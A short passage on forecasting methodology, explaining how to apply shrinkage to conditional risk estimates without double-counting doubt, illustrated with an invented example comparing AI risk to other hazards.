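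A forecaster can combine shrinkage with conditional forecasts, provided they correct different parts of the estimate. Shrinking the conditional risks makes more sense than shrinking the total, because the conditional risks are the part that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The forecaster can then use evidence about AI progress to weight the fast and slow scenarios. Shrinking the total because advanced AI seems far off, and then giving more weight to slow progress, would count the same doubt twice.

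In the invented example, faster expected progress raised AI's estimated risk from just below that of the other hazards to well above it, at 5.3% against 3.0%. If shrinkage then cut AI's conditional risks to a third of their original size and left the other hazards unchanged, AI's estimated risk would fall to 1.8%. Cutting the conditional risks by slightly less than half would also put AI below the other hazards again.
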